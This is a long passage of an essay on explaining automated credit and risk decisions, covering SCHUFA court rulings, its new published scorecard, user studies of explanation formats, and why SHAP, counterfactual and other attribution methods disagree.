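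The federal judges also said that, if the presumption held, SCHUFA would have to do more than list types of data with grades from "++" to "–". It would have to explain how it arrived at these grades, how it weighted the types of data against each other, and why there were conspicuous differences such as those between the man's scores. The judges did not think the GDPR entitled him to an account of how scientifically reliable the model was. The Bayreuth court had remarked that a probability is a probability when it refused a similar request.

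The ruling's objection to vague wording supports the use of leave-one-out scores, though the ruling does not require them. An order to disclose the "strongest" criteria does not specify how many SCHUFA must name or how it should measure strength. The Bayreuth order specifies a calculation, so a court can check whether SCHUFA has done it, but someone must first define "without" and "similar".

None of these courts required disclosure of the cut-off, the one figure needed to turn a score into a counterfactual. The banks set the cut-off, and the claimants had sued SCHUFA or its regulator instead.

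### Twelve criteria with published points

While these cases went on, SCHUFA was replacing the score at issue. The old system used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025). Blasek also reports that SCHUFA dates its push for transparency to 2022, the year before the CJEU ruled against it. The company announced a simpler score in April 2025 and began introducing it in spring 2026.

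The new score uses 12 criteria and runs from 100 to 999, with higher values indicating better credit, according to Particle.news' *Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score With Free Digital Access*. People can see their score and the entries behind it free of charge after registering online. SCHUFA has published the points for each criterion, so anyone with their own data can calculate the score in three steps:

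1. Find the value on file for each criterion, such as the age of the oldest credit card.
2. Look up the points for that value.
3. Add up the 12 numbers.

The score is *p*₁(*x*₁) + *p*₂(*x*₂) + … + *p*₁₂(*x*₁₂), where *x*ₖ is the person's value on criterion *k* and *p*ₖ(*x*ₖ) is the number of points published for that value. Changing one criterion from *a* to *b* changes the score by *p*ₖ(*b*) − *p*ₖ(*a*), whatever the other 11 values are. The local effect of a given change is therefore the same for everybody, and one criterion cannot mask the effect of another.

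Such a score makes most of the methods in the earlier sections unnecessary. The model is already a short sum, so there is no need for a local surrogate to approximate it or random samples to estimate its Shapley values. People can see where they lost the most points by comparing their points with the maximum for each criterion. They can find a counterfactual by looking for the easiest combination of changes that adds enough points. If SCHUFA really uses the published table, the explanation is also faithful, because it is the model itself. Rudin had urged organisations to use this kind of model for high-stakes decisions.

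A scorecard of this kind also answers the question about similar items. The invented lender could not publish separate points for a missed payment and a high debt ratio, because they share a deduction. It would have to put them in one row:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting points | 560 |
| No missed payment in the past year and no high debt ratio | 100 |
| Long credit history | 40 |

The refused applicant scores 560 and can see that earning the 100 points requires solving both problems. The lender has already grouped the two problems, so no court has to decide whether they are of the same kind.

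The table gives the points for each criterion but not the effect of each action a customer might take. Replacing an old bank account with a cheaper one, for example, could affect several criteria at once, so the customer has to work out which entries will change before adding up the points.

SCHUFA also publishes the points without the Federal Court's condition, so a customer who has never lost a contract can look them up in advance. This is roughly what Hubrig wants the law to guarantee, although she doubts that the new score is as transparent as SCHUFA says. Old scores and any bank-specific scorecards that SCHUFA keeps remain a matter for the courts.

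### Complaints about the new score

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. The federation warns that these are detailed accounts of especially striking cases and do not show how often such problems occur. They can still show what people fail to understand when a company has published its points.

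Many people complained that their score fell when the system changed, although their finances had not. Some went from "excellent" to "acceptable". One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts felt wronged by a score of 695. SCHUFA had told customers that old and new scores were not comparable. The published points explain the new score, but explaining the fall would also require the old weights.

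Other people understood the criteria and disagreed with them. One regularly compared prices and lost points for switching providers. Another asked what their flat had to do with their finances. A third objected that counting the age of the oldest credit card penalised young people and anyone who had never wanted a card. These complaints result partly from openness, since few people could have made them about a secret formula with 250 criteria. But publishing the points does not justify them. SCHUFA presumably has statistics showing that people with older cards repay more reliably, and the customers were asking for that kind of reason, which the Wiesbaden court had also required.

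A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of his age as risks. He had lived at his address and held his bank account for only a short time, and he had no credit history. Even if the score has no criterion for age, several of its criteria may act as proxies for it. He can see exactly how many points he is missing, but he can only wait for his accounts to get older.

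Some customers had problems with their data or with SCHUFA's replies rather than with the model. One disputed how long SCHUFA said he had lived at his address, and SCHUFA would correct the entry only if he supplied an official certificate of residence, which he would have to pay for. Others received general replies to specific questions, or no reply at all. The published points show how much correcting an entry would change a score, but not where the entry came from.

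The federation also asks how people can find out what a score means for a particular loan or phone contract. Someone with 695 points still doesn't know whether a bank requires 690 or 720.

### Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act

The Bayreuth court had held that no German law validly authorised SCHUFA's automated scoring. The government had drafted one in response to the CJEU's 2023 ruling, but parliament's term ended before it could vote. The next parliament passed a new version on 17 April 2026, as part of the law that implements the Consumer Credit Directive. The provision took effect on 20 November as section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act.

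The section gives credit scoring its first comprehensive basis in German law. According to a federal government answer published by the Bundestag, it sets detailed rules on the kinds of data a score may use. vzbv says it also makes the transparency requirements more specific, while people will continue to enforce their individual rights under the GDPR.

According to Pfitzer, the Federal Court of Justice held that the right to an explanation does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful. A customer who loses a contract can therefore demand an explanation even from a credit agency that complies fully with the new rules on data.

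The limits on data may be more contentious than the duty to explain. Bitkom (2026), a trade association for digital companies, objected in February that the draft banned the use of address data without exception. Such a ban is easy to apply when people get a lower score for living in a poor district, but it is less clear what it would mean for the time someone has lived at their current address, which counts in SCHUFA's new score. The Bayreuth court, which had faced the same difficulty, doubted that the number of a person's past addresses was "address data" and accepted SCHUFA's unchallenged claim that people who move often are harder for creditors to reach and more likely to miss payments.

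## What judges and applicants make of each kind of explanation

SCHUFA's customers can now calculate their own scores, but an accurate explanation is of little use to people who misread it. Researchers have put much less work into testing explanations on people than into generating them. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites surveys covering more than 350 algorithms for producing counterfactuals. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 7 percent of papers proposing such methods had tested them on users.

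Existing experiments measure three things. Some measure whether people feel informed or fairly treated. Others test whether people understand the model, usually by having them predict its output. A few test whether people make a better choice, such as disputing a wrong entry. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the others. A letter that gave the short credit history as the reason might satisfy the invented lender's applicant completely and still be wrong. Another applicant might know exactly how the score works and still not notice that the missed payment on file is someone else's.

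### Perceived justice in loans, insurance and promotions

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles of explanation that they thought might satisfy the GDPR:

- **Input influence** listed the factors with a positive or negative weight for each, which is feature importance.
- **Sensitivity** stated how much each factor would have to differ to reverse the decision, which amounts to a set of one-factor counterfactuals.
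- **Case-based** explanations described the most similar person in the training data.
- **Demographic** explanations gave statistics on people of the same age, sex, income or occupation.

In one invented case, a 35-year-old driver called Sarah does not get the cheapest car insurance. The case-based explanation describes Claire, a 38-year-old with similar driving habits who had an accident the following year.

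Nineteen people in a British city talked through 15 such cases in a laboratory. They liked explanations that suggested something to do. One participant approved of a loan refusal because it came with alternatives, such as earning £2,000 more or borrowing less. Another said nobody could act on the fact that 1.5 percent of women had had their accounts frozen. Several objected to judging one person by what another had done, and the explanation given to Sarah cites only Claire's accident.

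Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments in which people rated whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether it used appropriate factors and whether the person affected deserved the outcome. In the larger one, 325 people each judged 12 cases with a single style of explanation or none. The style made almost no difference to their ratings. Two comparisons reached statistical significance, one of them narrowly (p = 0.046). Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about once in 20 tests.

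In the other experiment, 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each with a different style of explanation. This time the style mattered, and people consistently rated case-based explanations as less fair than sensitivity-based ones. A lender that sends everyone the same kind of letter therefore can't expect the format to change many opinions of its fairness, though customers who apply to several lenders might notice the difference.

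People's sense that they understand a decision is also a poor predictor of whether they accept it. Understanding the process had a correlation of only 0.36 with thinking the outcome was deserved, compared with 0.69 for thinking the process was fair. This fits the complaints from SCHUFA customers who understood the new criteria and disliked them.

In later studies, explanations mattered somewhat more. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which feature importance and counterfactuals together received the highest fairness ratings. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), a study of about 200 people, satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested changes seemed feasible and whether people trusted them to work. Both criteria are reasonable, but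 a false counterfactual could also score well if it looked easy to follow.

Job seekers seem to value procedure for more than reducing mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 Americans to choose between hiring systems with randomly varied error rates, explanations, appeals and other features. Respondents did not value an appeal, an opt-out or a bias audit more when the error rate was higher.

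### Eight judges and a pretrial risk score

Professionals, who see many scores and have to make the decision themselves, may react differently from ordinary people. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight sitting judges in two American states, all from districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment scores defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of a new arrest and of missing a court date. It uses only nine factors, including age and criminal record, and local rules convert the scores into recommended conditions for release.

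Each judge read about invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa, decided whether to release each one, and explained their thinking aloud. The researchers then showed the judges counterfactuals, which listed every change to the defendant's record that would on its own make the recommendation stricter or more lenient, such as one missed court date instead of two. They then asked whether the judges wanted to change their decisions.

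All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes in the counterfactuals for facts. One asked whether the defendant now had only one missed court date. Others could not see how the recommendation for the same man could become both stricter and more lenient. When a counterfactual added a pending charge, judges wanted to know what the charge was. In a real court, this mistake could lead a judge to detain someone because of a hypothetical conviction.

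Once the researchers had explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them. They said their job was to decide about the actual defendant, whose record had not changed. After seeing this in the first four interviews, the researchers gave the other four judges a live presentation on what counterfactuals were and how to use them. Nearly all of them could then explain the idea correctly, but they still didn't use it in their decisions.

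Judges are used to counterfactual reasoning because the but-for test requires them to ask what would have happened if a person had acted differently. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that judges had difficulty with counterfactual explanations because these described the defendant with a different past to show how the model worked.

The judges were right that a hypothetical record is not evidence about a defendant, but they missed that the list showed which entries the recommendation depended on. One judge did see a use for this. If a recommendation depended on an old missed court date, the judge might give that entry less weight for a defendant who had since been through treatment and turned their life around. The same judge would also question the score if one small change moved the recommendation by several steps.

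Stating the local effect directly might work better, for example by saying that the second missed court date made the recommendation one step stricter. Yacoby and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest letting judges ask the model about particular changes instead of giving them a long list.

### Predicting the model's output

Tests of understanding have had mixed results. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared explanations for two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and predicting an area's type of forest cover. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, feature importance and counterfactuals improved people's understanding of the reoffending model by similar amounts, but on the forest task counterfactuals made people feel that they understood the model without improving their understanding.

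VanNostrand and colleagues tested whether a range works better than a single figure. They gave 252 people explanations of loan refusals by a random forest that used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the amount and length of the loan. Some people saw one set of values that would have led to approval. Others saw ranges within which every combination would have led to approval. Those shown ranges answered more of the 12 test questions correctly and were more confident. Whether the explanation used numbers, sentences or a picture made no significant difference to understanding.

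This supports the proposal by Günther and colleagues that lenders state the range over which an explanation holds. But ranges may not teach people much about the model as a whole. Röber and colleagues had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of a model, showing them importance scores, single counterfactuals, ranges or no explanation. When people could see the model's prediction, those who saw ranges made better estimates than those who saw no explanation. The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, although Röber and colleagues call the result clear evidence that ranges are superior. Participants then had to predict, without help, what price the model would give a house, and no type of explanation made them better at it.

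The results of the two experiments are compatible if ranges mainly help people answer questions about the case the ranges describe. That help is often enough for a refused applicant, who wants to know about one application.

### Spotting a mistake and deciding whether to challenge it

In a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cited by VanNostrand and colleagues, importance scores made people better at predicting a model's behaviour but worse at detecting its mistakes. The largest trial on credit decisions found something similar.

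Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, ran an experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. They asked 8,860 adults to imagine themselves as applicants and accept or challenge five decisions, and paid them for each right answer. Two decisions were correct. In the third, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account, although the applicant's profile showed none. In the other two, the algorithm relied too heavily on debt collection or ignored important information, such as an income of £280,000.

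The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four explanations. The first, a data overview, listed everything the algorithm could have used, with averages for past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm did use, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule. The table shows the percentage of people who succeeded with the data overview, and the difference from that figure in percentage points for each of the other explanations.

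| Outcome | Data overview | Factors and importance | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the wrong entry | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the failure to consider relevant factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

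The explanations that taught people more about the algorithm also made them more confident and less likely to object when its logic was poor. People shown the data overview accepted the two correct decisions about as often as everyone else, so the overview did not simply make them more suspicious.

Belton and colleagues suspect that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether it made sense. The drop after adding the rule supports this, since the last two explanations differed only in that rule. The result for the ignored income may also have a simpler cause, because the data overview showed that income beside the average for past applicants, while the other explanations left it out because the algorithm had not used it.

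An American refusal notice also lists only factors the lender used. On this evidence, readers may be less likely to notice that the lender has overlooked something in their favour.

Better judgement in the experiment does not always mean a better legal choice. An applicant has something definite to correct when an entry is wrong, but a lender that ignores a high income may only be predicting poorly, which in most places is not illegal in itself. Over 90 percent of people in every group caught the wrong entry by comparing two records, so the choice of explanation hardly mattered for that problem. This fits Huang and Grote's advice to show people the record when the concern is an error in the data. The trial did not include counterfactuals, so it can't show whether they would have hidden the mistake.

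### Planning a second application

Upadhyay and colleagues tested counterfactuals for what seems to be their best use, helping rejected applicants decide what to change. Participants acted as careers advisers to students whom an algorithm had rejected for internships. Each student's CV rated four skills from zero to five stars, and the adviser chose courses to improve them before the student reapplied. The rejection letter contained either a counterfactual, which gave exact improvements to make, or "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills. Advisers earned a bonus for a successful application, and a larger one if the student could reapply sooner.

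The algorithm had no information about the course timetable. In half the cases, the courses in the counterfactual took two terms, and in the rest they took three, although a different combination would have worked in two. This is the problem Barocas and colleagues had described, in which advice does not account for facts about a person's life that the lender cannot see.

Among the 100 people counted in the first experiment, both kinds of letter led to similar success rates. But when the timetable conflicted with the counterfactual, advisers given the counterfactual chose slower plans. Most of them focused on getting the student accepted, while advisers given reason codes more often considered speed too.

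Two follow-up experiments of similar size tested possible improvements. Adding the size of each skill's influence to the list did not help. Offering two counterfactuals led to a higher success rate than reason codes did, but the plans were still slower when the timetable interfered. In all three experiments, people liked reason codes least.

This is good evidence that counterfactuals are not always best for recourse. But the hidden model added up the four skills with fixed weights, so improving one always helped, whatever the others were. A ranked list works well for such a model, but not for the invented lender's model, where the applicant has to solve two problems together.

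### Small samples and invented refusals

Eight judges are too few to show how common a reaction is. The researchers found them partly through personal referrals, and even in a random sample, a reaction shared by all eight would be compatible with a true share as low as about 69 percent of judges. The interviews do show that experienced judges can misunderstand a counterfactual after a tutorial and comprehension questions, which is reason enough to test counterfactuals before using them in court.

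With 8,860 people, Belton and colleagues could detect differences of two percentage points, but they used only one example of each kind of mistake. Another wrong entry might have been much harder to spot than a debt collection account that did not exist.

The design of an experiment can also change its result, as Binns and colleagues found when they let people compare styles. In the simulations in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), the measured effect of a risk score was larger when one judge received it in every case and another in none than when both received it in half their cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, criticises laboratory studies that tell participants immediately whether their predictions were right. It adds that participants usually see only information relevant to risk, whereas the judges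 in Yacoby and colleagues' study paid close attention to the alleged facts of the case.

No participant in the credit experiments had lost a loan because of the decision they were judging, and only a quarter of those in Binns and colleagues' larger experiment had ever applied for one. Participants also rated explanations that the researchers had written, so a faithful explanation had no advantage over a false one. Challenging a decision took a click in the experiments, whereas one SCHUFA customer had to pay for an official certificate to dispute an entry. The experiments can therefore show that people misread an explanation, but not how many of those who understood it would complain.

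*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) studies what legal experts expect of explanations under the GDPR. Lawyers can judge whether a text covers what the law requires, but Austria's data protection authority also wants an average person to understand it. A credit agency could test this fairly cheaply by giving its letter to a few hundred people and asking them, as VanNostrand and colleagues did, which changed applications would succeed.

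## When explanation methods disagree about the same decision

An applicant who understands an explanation may still be unable to rely on it, because another method can explain the same decision differently. In FinRegLab's tests on lending models, even tools that performed well could identify different factors for the same applicant. If a refused applicant sued, the lender could present whichever explanation helped its case, and the applicant's expert could present a different one.

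Explanation methods can disagree without anyone making a mistake. For the invented lender's applicant, Shapley values measured against a person with no problems rank the short history last, while leave-one-out scores rank it first.

### Measuring disagreement on COMPAS and credit data

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers, because the methods use different scales. They cared whether the methods picked the same top factors, put them in the same order and agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the output.

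The researchers turned these concerns into measures. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the sets of *k* factors that two methods rank highest, their feature agreement is

|*T*₁ ∩ *T*₂| / *k*

which is the share of top factors they have in common. Stricter versions count a shared factor only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. Two more measures compare the order of all the factors. One is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, and the other is rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For the invented lender's applicant, the two calculations have a feature agreement of zero when *k* is 1.

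Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods. Two were LIME and Kernel SHAP, and the other four use gradients, the rates at which a model's output changes as each factor changes slightly. The researchers applied the methods to models trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data (4,937 defendants and seven factors), the German credit data (1,000 borrowers and 20 factors), news articles and photographs. The COMPAS models predicted whether the COMPAS software had rated a defendant as low or high risk.

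On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on the German data, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME's and Kernel SHAP's rankings of image regions had a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods' rankings of single pixels were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001.

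In the COMPAS comparison, the results for order and sign are better evidence than the overlap between top-five lists. There were only seven factors, so any two lists had to share at least three, and two random lists would share 71 percent on average. That is just under the 75 percent below which Krishna and colleagues count a real disagreement. The German models were also poor, with accuracies of 64 to 73 percent, when calling every borrower a good risk would be right about 70 percent of the time. Methods might agree more about a model that had learned more from its data.

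### How practitioners choose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists five pairs of conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67 percent of the time and the Gradient times Input method 7 percent of the time.

About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared, rather than the explanation itself. In another third, they said that an explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor test in a dispute, because the most valuable explanation may be one that nobody expected, such as one showing that a model relies on race.

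Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to do so. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent used ad hoc rules or were unsure, is 12 of these 14 people. The sample is small, but the participants were specialists, and a judge would probably do no better.

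### Different calculations and different models

Many of the methods disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model is a simple sum in which one factor has a weight of 3, and a person's value for that factor is 0. Two methods then give different numbers, and both are correct. The gradient is 3, because raising the factor by 1 would raise the output by 3. Gradient times Input multiplies the gradient by the person's value and gives 0, because the factor adds nothing to this person's output.

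*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that it would be strange for methods that compute different quantities to agree. It proposes checking first that the two methods explain the same output and divide the data into the same factors, then that they use the same baseline and fill in absent factors the same way, and finally that neither uses too small a sample. A difference is a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

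*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreements like the one between the invented lender's rankings partly to how methods treat interactions between factors. Shapley values divide the shared deduction of 100 points between the missed payment and the high debt, while leave-one-out scores assign it to neither.

The *GRANITE* method looks for groups of cases within which explanations agree. Among the lender's applicants without high debt, a missed payment always lowers the score by 100 points and a short history lowers it by 40, so both calculations give the same result. They also agree among applicants with high debt, where a missed payment has no effect on the score. But the refused applicant is in this second group and would learn that the missed payment doesn't matter, which is true only until the applicant pays off the debt.

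Explanations can also differ between models that make the same decisions. A competitor that took off 100 points for a missed payment and another 100 for high debt would approve and refuse exactly the same people as the invented lender. Yet its leave-one-out effects for the refused applicant would be −100 for the missed payment, −100 for high debt and −40 for the short history, so the short history would rank last instead of first.

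In a test on 24 data sets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models with identical predictions could give substantially different importance scores. The scores mostly agreed between models of the same type, but not between models of different types. A lender's choice of boosted trees over logistic regression therefore partly determines which reasons its customers will receive.

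*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when factors are correlated. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, and one model relies mainly on income while another, equally accurate, relies mainly on savings. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and savings first for the other, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving the two factors unranked, which makes it incomplete. That would be honest, but it is hard to reconcile with the Fair Credit Reporting Act's demand for key factors "in the order of their importance".

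Developers can make the problem less visible. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer choosing how much disagreement remains. A court should not take such agreement as a sign that the explanations are right.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether importance scores can show what would happen if a factor changed. Their theorem covers every method that has two particular properties, including SHAP. Let *f* be the model, *x* the person's record, μ the baseline population and Φⱼ the score for factor *j*.

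- **Complete.** As with Shapley values, the scores add up to the gap from the baseline average: Σⱼ Φⱼ(*f*, μ, *x*) = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)], where *X* is drawn from μ.
- **Linear.** If the model is a sum of separate parts, *f*(*x*) = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ), each factor's score depends only on its own part: Φⱼ(*f*, μ, *x*) = Φ(*f*ⱼ, μⱼ, *x*ⱼ).

Now suppose an applicant wants to know whether the output rises or falls as income increases near its present level. The applicant can use any rule at all for guessing this from the importance scores. Call the rule's chance of recognising a rising model its specificity and its chance of recognising a falling one its sensitivity, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

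specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee a better result than a coin toss. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as a model that responds to a factor and one that ignores it.

An example with one factor shows why. Two lenders consider only income, both give an applicant earning £30,000 a score of 600, and both have an average score of 650. Completeness requires income to have an importance of −50 in each case. But one lender's scores may rise with income around £30,000 while the other's fall, as long as scores at much higher or lower incomes bring both averages to 650. The importance score combines the effect of income around £30,000 with its effect at much higher or lower incomes, and the applicant can't separate the two.

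The theorem requires factors that vary continuously and a model flexible enough to bend in this way, such as a neural network. The invented lender has only yes-or-no factors, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the same problem arises. Another lender might simply take off 50 points for a missed payment, 50 for high debt and 40 for a short history. Both lenders have a cut-off of 650, and both give the refused applicant a score of 560 and Shapley values of −50, −50 and −40.

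| Problems removed | Invented lender | Lender with separate deductions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 560, refuse | 560, refuse |
| Missed payment | 560, refuse | 610, refuse |
| Missed payment and short history | 600, refuse | 650, approve |
| Missed payment and high debt | 660, approve | 660, approve |

An applicant who saw only the importance scores could not tell which lender had sent them. To be approved by the invented lender, the applicant would have to resolve both large problems. At the other lender, the applicant could keep the high debt and wait for the other two problems to pass.

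The theorem is about guarantees, so SHAP values can still be useful in some cases. For example, they reveal a model's behaviour if the model is known to be a simple sum. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied typical performance. For one very simple family of curves, they proved that the importance score has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

They then trained neural networks on eight data sets, including one on credit approvals, and tested whether importance scores could be used to tell which way to change a factor and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which are not complete and use only nearby records, sometimes did much better on tables of data but not on images. Cheon and colleagues' results for SHAP on lending data support the same conclusion.

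### A decisive factor with a score of zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They start from sets of factors that are sufficient for an output, meaning that the output is guaranteed as long as those factors keep the person's values, whatever the other factors are. A factor is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any factor were removed. In the invented lender's refusal, the missed payment is sufficient alone, and so is the high debt. The short history is irrelevant.

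The applicant learns more from these sets than from a ranking. To reverse the refusal, the applicant has to change at least one factor in every sufficient set, which here means removing both the missed payment and the high debt. In general, the minimal sufficient sets determine all the minimal combinations of changes that could reverse a decision, and vice versa.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example in which Shapley values conflict with this logic. A model has two yes-or-no factors:

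| Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

For a person with both factors, factor 1 alone guarantees an output of 1. If the four combinations of factors are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Adding factor 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but adding it after factor 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel out, so factor 1 has a Shapley value of zero. Factor 2 has a Shapley value of 0.25, even though it makes no difference to this person's output.

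Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that misleading cases exist for any number of factors, but the proof doesn't show how often they occur in practice. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) contains a response to the objection that its examples are artificial, which is that there are a vast number of them. But because the examples were constructed rather than sampled from lenders' models, their number doesn't show how common such cases are in lending.

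A better defence of Shapley values is that they measure something different. In the example, factor 1 really has no net effect on the expected output compared with the average. This justifies the mathematics, but it does not help a lender that gives the scores as its reasons in a refusal notice.

The critics have since proposed a fix. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the function *v*(*S*) that assigns a value to each set of factors, rather than to Shapley's method of dividing the total. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a replacement function inspired by the study of voting power. In the simplest version, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the set is sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. Factor 1 in the example then gets all the credit. For the invented lender's refusal, the missed payment and the high debt each get half the credit, and the short history gets none.

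The repaired scores leave out irrelevant factors. However, like the weights in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' toy system, they do not show whether one problem or both must be removed to change the decision, while the list of sufficient sets does. The repaired scores are also at least as hard to compute as the old ones.

### Explanations from an interested party

When many calculations are defensible, it matters who chooses among them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank and a customer it has refused. If two explanations conflict, the developer can investigate further, but the bank can send the customer the one that is harder to challenge.

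The bank has several choices to make, and each can change the explanation:

- **The method.** For one person in a set of US census data, SHAP gave a large weight to age, while scores based on counterfactuals from DiCE put capital gains first.
- **The counterfactual.** On the German credit data, every borrower had more than 100.
- **The model.** A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions about diabetes patients, but their SHAP scores could differ even where the predictions matched.
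- **The comparison group.** In a constructed example, comparing a person with their own group instead of everyone moved almost all the importance from one factor to another.

None of these choices requires dishonesty, and an outsider would struggle to show that any of them was wrong. Researchers have also shown that a model can be built to produce misleading explanations. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an explanation chosen by one side cannot settle a dispute, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision that a court could check the explanation against.

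They add that an examiner can only confirm that an explanation matches the model by running the model on other inputs. But an examiner who can do that no longer needs the explanation, and can test directly for discrimination or anything else in dispute.

This argument is convincing for importance scores but less so for counterfactuals. Running the model once on the altered record would confirm or refute a claim such as "You would have been approved without the missed payment and the high debt." The lender can still choose a convenient counterfactual, but sending a false one would be risky. Because a lender has good reason not to supply an explanation that names race, such an explanation is strong evidence against it, while one that leaves race out is only weak evidence in its favour.

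The argument about redundancy also applies to examiners but not to applicants. An applicant who has just been refused cannot run the bank's model, and may need an explanation to decide whether to hire someone who can.

### Fixed methods, query access and interpretable models

A regulator could remove much of the lender's discretion by fixing the method in advance. The rule would have to state whether to explain the score or the decision, which people to use as the baseline, how to fill in absent factors and how many samples to take. The Bayreuth court did part of this when it ordered leave-one-out scores from SCHUFA. Krishna and colleagues recommend first deciding what the explanation is for, then choosing the method that best serves that purpose. Fixing the method would make explanations from different lenders comparable, but each lender could still influence its explanations through its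 choice of model. The regulator could also prescribe a method that answers the wrong question.

Query access deals with that problem, because the other side can ask its own questions. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if there is a known limit, *L*, on how fast the output can change. If changing a factor by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, then *n* random tests detect this with a probability of

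1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, five tests have a 92 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent change in the output when one factor varies by up to 5 percent. The number of tests needed grows very quickly when factors vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten factors, though a computer can easily run that many. Eight tests are enough to learn everything about the invented lender.

The examiner would first need to check that the model still gives the disputed score for the applicant's stored record, in case the lender has replaced the model. If the lender was worried about its trade secrets, a neutral expert could run the tests, much as European courts can now examine secret information without passing it on. Bordt and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know which legal questions can be settled with query access to a model.

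Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using a model that people can read. She points out that an explanation that agrees with a black box 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and that one that always agreed would make the black box unnecessary. She also disputes that simple models must be less accurate. In her best-known example, a few rules using age, sex and prior offences predict rearrest in Broward County about as well as COMPAS.

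The experiments in this section give her some support. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the neural network on both the COMPAS and the German data, although tree-based models beat logistic regression by four to eight percentage points. On the German data, Bordt and colleagues' logistic regression was right 74 percent of the time and their boosted trees 76 percent. A large lender might well pay for a gain of two percentage points, but it should have to show that gain before claiming it needs a black box.

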